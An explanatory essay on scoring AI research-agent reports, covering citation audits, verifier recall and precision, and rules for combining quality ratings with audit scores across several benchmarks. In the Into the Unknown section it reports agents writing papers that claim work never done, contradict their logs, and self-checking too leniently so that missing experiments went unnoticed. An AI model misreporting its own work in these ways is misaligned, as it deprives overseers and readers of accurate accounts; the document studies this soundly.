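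Most reports in a set can need correcting even when the sources support most of their claims. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes an AI system that screens start-ups for a British investment fund. The system reads a company's pitch, searches the web and the official company register, and writes a report with numbered sources. Two analysts checked all 240 cited claims in 20 reports. The sources fully supported 84.2 percent of the claims and at least partly supported 93.3 percent, yet 14 of the 20 reports needed correcting.

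These results are consistent, because the reports averaged 12 cited claims each. If each claim independently had an 84.2 percent chance of full support, only about 13 percent of reports (0.842¹²) would have no flawed claims. But 30 percent needed no correction, perhaps because errors clustered in certain reports or because the analysts let some partly supported claims stand.

The analysts made 29 corrections. They qualified 12 overstated or partly supported claims, removed or replaced 8 unsupported ones, added missing material issues in 6 cases and repaired 3 citations. Altogether they found 9 material issues that the reports hadn't mentioned, a category that includes contradictions with a company's official filings. Counting these omissions as nine additional failures would lower the score only from 84.2 to 81.1 percent (202 ÷ 249), although any one of them might matter more to an investor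 than all the minor errors together.

DealsFlow also shows why audits are useful. The analysts gave the same initial verdict on 92.9 percent of claims. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.751. People evidently agree much more readily when checking a specific claim against a specific page than when judging which of two reviews has better support. Verifying sources and correcting errors took only nine and a half minutes per report on average.

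The best way to deal with the problem of counting all errors equally is to report material errors separately. To test whether an error is material, an auditor can replace the false statement with the correct one and see whether the conclusion still follows. Suppose a report recommends that a school buy a heat pump because it will pay for itself in 8 years. If the true figure is 9 years, the school should probably still buy it, but not if the true figure is 25 years and the pump lasts 20. For an omission, the auditor adds the missing fact and checks the conclusion in the same way.

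Tang and Carson didn't rate the severity of the errors, so we don't know how many of the 29 corrections could have changed an investment decision. Rating severity requires judgement, because an error can matter to one reader and not to another. But an error's severity is a narrower question than a report's overall quality, and an auditor can record each rating for others to dispute. Auditors can also check the most important claims first, or require a report to get them right in order to pass.

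### Better automated checkers

Many complaints about automated audits date from when the checkers were much weaker. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), human-only teams checking social science papers found significantly more major errors than teams that used AI.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that automated verifiers have improved rapidly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, economists at the University of Zurich, run a project that generated 1,000 papers evaluating public policies, far too many to check by hand. To test automated verifiers, they drew up a classification of errors called CRED and measured recall, the share of known errors that a verifier detects. Recall was around 30 percent for the first "reasoning" models, about 18 months before the study. By February 2026 the best models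 detected five in six known errors, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol detected 99 percent. The lowest price for 50 percent recall fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99 percent recall applies to papers with a single error. Recall is lower when a paper contains several, as a poor research report usually does. The test also covers only the kinds of error in the classification. The verifiers' confidence scores are too unreliable for deciding which papers a person can safely skip.

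Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a verifier could reach 100 percent recall by flagging every sentence. With expert help, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested precision, the share of flagged errors that are real. They used an older model, Codex 5.5, so their result doesn't describe the verifier that reached 99 percent recall.

Precision depends on how common errors are as well as on the verifier:

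precision = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of claims that are wrong, r is recall and f is the share of correct claims that the verifier wrongly flags. Suppose a verifier has 99 percent recall and wrongly flags 5 percent of correct claims. For 1,000 claims, the results would be:

| Share of claims that are wrong | Real errors flagged | Correct claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
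| 2% | about 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 20% | 198 | 40 | 83% |

The same verifier is useful for a careless report, but seven in ten of its warnings about a careful one would be false. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that detect invented references, similarly concludes that the false alarm rate matters most in choosing a tool when invented references are rare and reviewers have little time. Recall matters more if such references are common or if missing one would have serious consequences.

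A recent audit of astrophysics papers shows how false alarms can spread widely. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes a widely shared post that said Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published work. The project screened about 50,000 papers, mostly for signs such as plagiarism and retractions, and checked only 659 in detail. Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the alleged errors in papers he knew. The first on the list was a paper's claim that simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and that the AI's correction relied too heavily on a single calibration that astronomers generally avoid.

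Durrett concludes that many of the errors the AI checker reported were its own mistakes. A few examples can't establish what share of them were, but they show the danger of publishing a checker's output as a count of errors. An agent that automatically revised a report using such output could replace true statements with false ones.

### Error rates in human work

A reader who learns that 84 percent of a report's cited claims are fully supported also needs to know what percentage a person would have achieved. Tang and Carson compared how long analysts took with and without DealsFlow, but not the quality of the finished assessments, so their comparison doesn't show whether DealsFlow is more or less accurate than the analysts.

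Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a rough comparison from *The Economist*. An AI verifier checked the 1,000 papers from the Zurich project and found errors in all 1,000 and severe errors in 842. For human work, a company called Refine reviewed 100 papers accepted by the five leading economics journals in 2026. Several AI models examined each paper, and a person then looked for serious errors. Refine flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

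*The Economist* acknowledges that the two exercises aren't directly comparable. The checkers were different, and a person looked for serious errors only in the human-written papers. The journals are also among the most selective in economics, and their papers have already been through peer review. Most research agents do work that would otherwise go to a junior analyst with a few days to spend on it, so the gap would probably be smaller if the comparison were with ordinary human reports.

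Other checks have found many discrepancies in published research. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that used an automatic tool, statcheck, to recalculate about 250,000 statistical results in psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had an LLM rerun the calculations behind 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78 percent) of the articles, counting their appendices. A discrepancy may be a rounding difference in an appendix, so the 78 percent isn't the share of articles with wrong conclusions.

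Material errors are again much rarer than errors in general. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that a checker based on GPT-5 flagged at least one objective error in 99.2 percent of papers from leading AI conferences and journals, with an average of 4.7 per paper. But only 31 percent of NeurIPS papers and 24 percent of ICLR papers had an error that might affect how readers interpret the results.

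The share of papers with at least one error is a poor baseline because long papers give a checker many chances to be wrong. If a checker wrongly flags 5 percent of correct statements, and these mistakes are independent, it will wrongly report an error in more than 99 percent of flawless papers with 100 statements (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

When AI and human results differ, the human result may be the wrong one. Cowen's excerpt also describes a study in which Benjamin Kohler and colleagues had AI models reproduce 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Problems in the original papers caused about as many of the discrepancies as problems in the AI's work. With better models, a larger share came from the original papers. An auditor who treated the published results as correct would have blamed the AI for many errors it hadn't made.

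For a fair baseline, people and research agents would answer the same questions, and auditors would apply the same rules to every report without knowing which were written by people. The auditors would need to count material errors and omissions per report as well as the share of supported claims, because on that share alone a short human report with two serious errors could look worse than a long AI report with five.

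## Ways to combine the two scores into one judgement

People who prefer to keep the overall rating and the audit score separate sometimes still need a single judgement, such as when a manager picks one of two reports or a developer gives a model in training a single reward. They can average the two scores, multiply them, set a minimum for the audit score (a gate), or revise the rating based on the audit.

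Suppose two reports answer the same question. Readers rate report A at 0.9 out of 1. Its sources support 70 of its 100 claims, but only 3 of the 5 key claims its conclusion depends on. Readers rate report B at 0.6, but its sources support 96 of its 100 claims, including all 5 key claims.

| Rule | Report A | Report B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 0.80 | 0.78 | A |
| Average, 0.4 on rating and 0.6 on audit | 0.78 | 0.82 | B |
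| Product, all claims | 0.63 | 0.58 | A |
| Product, key claims only | 0.54 | 0.60 | B |
| Gate at 90 percent of claims | fails | passes | B |
| Audit revises the rating | 0.9 minus the revision | 0.6 | B, if A loses more than 0.3 |

### Weighted averages

combined score = w × overall rating + (1 − w) × audit score

Here w is the weight on the rating, from 0 to 1. The two reports tie when w is about 0.46. A therefore wins at 0.5 and B wins at 0.4, but few people could explain why 0.5 is the right weight rather than 0.4.

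Averaging the two scores lets a higher quality rating make up for unsupported claims at a fixed rate. With equal weights, an extra 0.1 on the rating offsets ten more unsupported claims per hundred, whether the report already had five or fifty. That trade-off might suit someone reading for general background, but it makes no sense for a table of drug doses.

The result also depends on how the scores are scaled. If the readers had used a scale from 1 to 5, the equivalents of 0.9 and 0.6 would be 4.6 and 3.4. Dividing these by 5 gives 0.92 and 0.68, not the original ratings, because the scale starts at 1 instead of 0. The equal-weight averages are then 0.81 for A and 0.82 for B, so B ranks higher.

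Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either, because a score that barely varies can't affect a ranking much. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, provide a good example. Their benchmark, MR DRE, tests how well research agents write and revise reports. It gives four separate scores and no total:

- coverage = a weighted rubric score
- citation faithfulness = supported claims ÷ claims with a citation
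- claim groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims
- presentation = share of ten yes-or-no questions about structure and style that the report passes

The table gives the scores of four agents' first drafts on one of the three question sets. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Agent | Coverage | Faithfulness | Groundedness | Presentation | Average of groundedness and presentation |
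|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar | 70.9 | 71.7 | 56.4 | 90.8 | 73.6 |
| DR Tulu | 60.7 | 64.7 | 46.3 | 98.2 | 72.3 |
| LangChain | 60.9 | 72.5 | 39.7 | 99.5 | 69.6 |
| OpenAI | 62.3 | 63.6 | 28.8 | 97.9 | 63.4 |

The average of the two scores ranks the agents in the same order as groundedness alone, and Perplexity comes first despite having the worst presentation. Groundedness varies by almost 28 points and presentation by less than 9. A developer could rescale the scores so that both vary equally, but then adding one very bad system would change every other system's total.

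Han and colleagues publish a total score for DEER, which is the unweighted mean of seven scores out of 10. Five are for the quality of the report and two are for its use of sources. One of those two, information integrity, reflects how well the sources support the claims.

| System | Information integrity | Information sufficiency | Mean of the five quality scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no web search | 2.11 | 4.16 | 6.99 | 5.89 |
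| Claude Opus 4.5, research agent | 5.96 | 5.66 | 6.05 | 5.98 |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 5.57 | 6.17 | 6.91 | 6.62 |

GPT-5.2 without web search has nearly the same total score as a full research agent, although it scores almost 4 points lower on integrity. Integrity is one of seven scores, so the gap lowers its total by only about half a point. The separate scores are more informative than the total, because they show that giving GPT-5.2 a search tool raised its integrity score by about 3.5 points and hardly changed its writing quality.

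Medical researchers had trouble with summary scores long before this. When they pool results from many clinical trials, they often want to give more weight to the better ones, and by the 1990s they had dozens of scales for scoring trial quality. Jüni and colleagues (1999) used 25 of these scales to score a set of trials that compared two types of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They then pooled the high-quality and low-quality trials separately.

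With six of the scales, the low-quality trials showed a significant advantage for the newer heparin and the high-quality trials did not. Seven scales gave the opposite result. A reviewer could therefore have reached either conclusion from the same trials, depending on the scale used. Across all 25 scales, the total score had no significant association with the size of the treatment effect.

Jüni and colleagues recommended looking at the relevant features of each trial one at a time. They found that trials exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by 35 percent on average when the people assessing the outcomes knew which drug each patient had received. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1 to 57 percent, and two other features they tested made no significant difference.

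Assendelft, Koes and colleagues, who had developed one of the 25 scales, objected to the comparison in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials* (2000) because Jüni and colleagues had tested a version published in 1991, which Assendelft's group had since changed. They agreed, however, that readers should be critical of how much such checklists differ.

Individual features aren't always better predictors than total scores. *Correlation of quality measures with estimates of treatment effect in meta-analyses* (2002) tested individual quality measures across a broader range of medicine. According to *Quality of studies included*, it covered 276 trials and found no association between treatment effects and double blinding or concealed allocation, two of the most widely used measures. The heparin study is therefore good evidence that a total score can mislead, but weaker evidence about what to use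 instead.

*Quality of studies included* also points out that many scales award marks for things that have little to do with a result's validity, such as clearly describing which patients were eligible. Rubrics for research reports can have the same fault, because marks for headings and an executive summary can offset those lost for a false claim.

### Products

combined score = overall rating × audit score

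Multiplying the two scores makes it harder for a strong score to compensate for a very weak one. If a report's audit score halves, its quality rating has to double to make up for it, and a report with no supported claims scores zero whatever its quality rating.

DEER's scores show the difference. The geometric mean is the equivalent of a product for seven scores: it multiplies them and takes the seventh root. Using it lowers GPT-5.2 without web search from 5.89 to 5.43 but the Claude research agent only from 5.98 to 5.91, which widens the gap between them from 0.09 to 0.48.

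One way to justify the product is to imagine a reader who takes a single claim from the report. If the claim holds up, the reader gets the full value of the report, and if it doesn't, the reader gets nothing. But relying on a false claim is often worse than having no report at all. If a failed claim does harm h, the expected value is

value = rating × audit score − h × (1 − audit score)

This is 0.63 − 0.30h for report A and 0.576 − 0.04h for report B. If a perfect report is worth 1, B is better whenever h is more than about 0.21. So although the plain product is higher for A, a reader who expects a bad claim to do at least a quarter as much harm as a perfect report does good should choose B.

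B also wins if only the key claims are counted, but five claims are very few. If the auditor wrongly failed one of A's key claims, A's true score is 4 out of 5 and its product is 0.72, which is higher than B's. An auditor who uses this rule should check each key claim more than once.

Researchers mostly use multiplication to combine narrower scores than these two. For example, Chen and colleagues' groundedness score is citation faithfulness multiplied by the share of claims with citations. OpenAI's agent scored 63.6 percent on faithfulness and 28.8 percent on groundedness, which implies that about 45 percent of its claims had citations. An agent that cites only its safest claims can score well on faithfulness, but its groundedness will be low. DoveScore, Zheng and colleagues' checker for misleading sequences of true statements, is also partly a product.

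Multiplying the two scores doesn't solve the problem of scales. If readers rate the reports from 1 to 5 and someone divides each rating by 5, the products are 0.64 for A and 0.65 for B, which again reverses the ranking.

### Gates

combined score = overall rating if the audit score is at least t, otherwise 0

With a threshold t of 90 percent, report A fails and report B keeps its rating of 0.6. A report below the threshold fails however high its rating, and accuracy beyond the threshold doesn't improve the combined score. For example, a report with a rating of 0.61 and 90 supported claims would beat B, which has 96.

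A gate based on a simple count can also miss the errors that matter most. A report with 95 supported claims out of 100 passes even if the five unsupported ones are its key claims. The remedy is a second gate that requires every key claim to be supported, since a mistake in one of them is likely to be a material error.

Reports close to the threshold can pass or fail by luck. Suppose sources support 88 percent of a report's claims, and an auditor checks a random sample of 40. The report should fail, but it has about a 47 percent chance of passing, because the sample will often contain four or fewer unsupported claims. A report with 96 percent support would pass about 98 percent of the time. The choice of checker matters even more. In Huang and colleagues' tests, two automated checkers judged the same set of claims, and one would have passed 33 percent of them and the other 91 percent.

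Some evaluations combine gates with comparisons. Wu and colleagues mention DR-Arena, which checks hard constraints and then compares reports on softer qualities.

### Into the Unknown

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI-written scientific papers, has the strictest gates. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 studies that would follow up on their own papers and that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its results become useless.

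The scientists also set the conditions that each follow-up had to meet. An AI model drafted the full instructions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. One draft asked for an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, which was changed to "at least four" in the final version.

Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 papers. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and the instructions listed every condition in advance. There was no time limit, and an agent that stopped early could return to its work for up to five rounds. Every agent had to submit its code and logs along with its paper.

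Each paper then faced three gates:

1. The integrity gate requires that the paper contain no fabrication and that its numbers match the logs.
2. The completeness gate requires all the files and records that the instructions asked for.
3. The scientist's standard requires the work to meet the success conditions that the scientist set.

Each gate's score is the share of its rubric items that the paper satisfies. Under the strict rule, a paper passes a gate only if it satisfies every item. Lee and colleagues also report a looser rule that requires 90 percent. A paper counts as valid only if it passes all three gates under the strict rule.

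The table gives their percentages as numbers of papers out of 15, with results under the looser rule in brackets. "Other items" are the ones on completeness and the scientist's standard.

| Agent | Integrity items met | Other items met | Passed integrity | Passed completeness | Met the scientist's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 (13) | 1 (8) | 0 (4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 (9) | 0 (4) | 0 (3) |
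| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 (9) | 0 (1) | 0 (3) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (2) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 (0) | 0 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the integrity gate. One of those was also complete, and none met the scientist's standard. The most common integrity failures were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work the agent never did (68). A reader who saw only the finished paper would have missed many of these faults.

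Missing records account for much of the failure on completeness. In 128 papers, required files, such as a dated plan written before the experiments ran, were missing or inadequate. A paper can lack such a file and still have correct results. On the science itself, 83 papers missed a target the scientist had set.

GPT-6 Astra met almost twice as many of the other items as GLM-5.3, but a total of zero hides that difference. Strict gates with many items nearly always produce this result. If a gate has 20 items and a paper has an independent 95 percent chance of meeting each one, the paper will pass only 36 percent of the time, and at 84 percent per item this falls to 3 percent. Four of GPT-6 Astra's papers came fairly close to passing, meeting at least 90 percent of the scientist's conditions.

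A strict gate also magnifies small disagreements between judges, because changing a single item can reverse the overall grade. Lee and colleagues had two AI judges grade the same 52 papers four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict all four times on about 93 to 95 percent of individual items, compared with 88 to 90 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But Claude gave the same overall grade all four times to only 57.7 percent of the papers, compared with 86.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The items on which Claude's verdict changed were more often ones that decided whether the paper passed.

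Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra as the judge for this reason, and counted an item as met only if at least three of its four verdicts agreed. GPT-6 Astra therefore graded its own papers, which ranked highest. They compared its grading with the scientists' opinions only on papers by three other agents.

In that comparison, each scientist read and commented on three anonymous follow-ups to their own paper. The table shows how many of the scientists' criticisms the rubric covered, and how often the judge agreed with those.

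| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Is it close to your own paper in quality or impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The gates therefore work well for the conditions they were written for, and less well for scientific merit. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story", which no rubric item covered. The comparison also measures only whether the judge recognises faults, so a judge that failed every paper would do well on it. Because there were no valid papers to test, nobody knows whether these gates would pass a good one.

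Agents can't be relied on to apply the gates to their own work. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods at two sizes, but its program scheduled them at only one. It then built a checker from the program's schedule instead of the original plan. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, and the agent never detected that four planned experiments were missing.

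### Critical flaws in medical reviews

Medicine has a gentler kind of gate. Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *AMSTAR 2*, published a tool for appraising systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a medical question. It has 16 items, and some of them are critical, such as whether the reviewers searched the literature adequately. The overall verdict depends on which items a review fails and not on its total:

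| Verdict | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|
| High confidence | none, or one that isn't critical |
| Moderate | more than one, but none critical |
| Low | one critical flaw |
| Critically low | more than one critical flaw |

A review with one critical flaw can't be rated above "low", even if it has no other flaws. If the five key claims in reports A and B are treated as critical items, A has two critical flaws and gets "critically low". B has four unsupported claims, none of them critical, and gets "moderate". These ratings are more informative than "fail" and "pass", because "moderate" shows that B has some faults.

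Most reviews can end up in the bottom category. *AMSTAR2 scores*, a table in Britain's NIHR Journals Library, lists 14 reviews with both a score and a verdict. Thirteen were "critically low", with scores from 1 to 11. The other scored 14 and was only "low". The verdicts give readers reason to be wary of all 14 reviews, but the scores are more useful for choosing the best of them.

### Audits that revise the rating

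An auditor can also report the results to the person or model that gave the rating, who then decides how much they matter:

revised rating = initial rating + sum of the changes to marks that depended on the checked claims

Report B keeps its 0.6, because all its key claims hold up. Report A's new rating depends on how much its two failed claims matter to its recommendation. If their failure undermines the recommendation, the reader might subtract 0.4, which lowers A from 0.9 to 0.5 and puts it below B. If the recommendation survives without them, the reader might subtract only 0.1, which leaves A ahead at 0.8. This method makes a distinction that no fixed formula can, but it has all the weaknesses of relying on the reader's judgement.

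Wu and colleagues use this rule in CompareDR, which covers 360 reports from nine systems. A judge, GPT-5.5, first gives each report a provisional score from 1 to 5 on each criterion. It can have one claim per criterion checked, but only if the result could change that score. A second model opens the sources cited in the passage and searches further if necessary. The judge can then revise the score only if the check has changed a fact that the score relied on. It can't lower the score because the checker couldn't open a source.

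Three cases show how this works:

- A report by Gemini described how one machine removes alcohol from wine, but cited a study of a different machine. Its score for evidence fell from 4 to 3.
- A task allowed only research from before May 2024. One report relied on an article dated simply "2024", which the checker traced to September. The score for following the time limit fell from 4 to 3.
- A report by OpenAI's agent explained why a type of monitoring software uses extra memory. The official documentation confirmed the explanation, and the score for evidence rose from 4 to 5.

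In the last case the report gained from the audit, which can't happen under a gate.

These changes have little effect on a report's total. Wu and colleagues weight responsiveness and evidence at 30 percent each, and insight and readability at 20 percent each. A fall from 4 to 3 takes 25 points off one criterion. If a task has three such criteria for evidence, and together they make up half of the evidence score, a fall in one of them lowers the total by about 1.25 points out of 100. The error can also count against the report when the judge compares it with others, as it did in the wine case.

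Perhaps for this reason, the checks didn't change how often the system agreed with people, which was in 69 of 80 pairs with or without them. But this was a poor test of fact-checking. A single reviewer chose the better report in each pair by reading the two reports, and apparently didn't have to open their sources. If a check reveals an error that the reviewer missed, it can only lower the agreement.

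The bigger weakness is that the judge has to suspect a claim before anyone checks it. If a judge picked two of report A's five key claims at random, it would have a 70 percent chance of finding at least one of the two failures but only a 10 percent chance of finding both. A judge that chooses well will do better, but one that trusts confident writing may do worse. Wu and colleagues also found mistakes by the checker, such as using the wrong publication year or lowering a score because a source was inaccessible, despite the rule. The advantage is that the checks used only about 16 percent of the evaluation's tokens.

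### Choosing a rule for the purpose

When ranking systems, it is usually best to report the two scores separately with a weighted average beside them. Random errors in single reports partly cancel out over many tasks, and an average can distinguish systems that all fail a gate. Whoever publishes the ranking should also give the range of weights over which the winner stays the same. For example, a reader who knew that the winner between reports A and B changes at a weight of 0.46 would know not to give A's lead much importance. The share of reports that pass a gate is a useful extra column, unless it is close to zero for every system.

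When deciding whether to accept a single report, it makes more sense to require that its key claims pass the audit before considering the quality rating. If two of the five claims behind report A's conclusion have no support, a slightly higher average than report B's doesn't help someone about to act on A. They could reject the report, or have the agent fix the two claims and then use the rating to decide whether to accept it.

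A corrected report would need a new audit from scratch, because agents often damage a report while revising it. When Chen and colleagues asked five agents to fix one gap in a report, the agents did so at least 90 percent of the time. But the new draft scored lower on 24 to 39 percent of the criteria that the first draft had at least partly met. Telling an agent only to reflect on its report and revise it could be worse. On one set of questions, Perplexity's presentation score rose from 90.8 to 95.4 while its groundedness fell from 56.4 to 8.3. Across all the questions, 68 percent of its revised reports had no citations.

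A strict gate doesn't work for training a model, because training requires a reward that rises when reports get slightly better. If the agent finds support for one more claim in report A, the score rises from 70 to 71 but the reward is still zero, and it stays zero for the next 18 improvements. All 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* would have earned the same reward.

An average rewards each improvement, but it lets the agent pursue whichever score is easier to raise, which may well mean adding polish. A product gives a larger reward for improving the weaker score. One more supported claim adds 0.009 to report A's product, while an extra 0.01 on its rating adds 0.007. For report B, the extra claim adds 0.006 and the higher rating adds about 0.01. A developer could train on a product, with extra weight on key claims, and keep a strict gate for release decisions. The gate should use a different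 checker from the one used in training.
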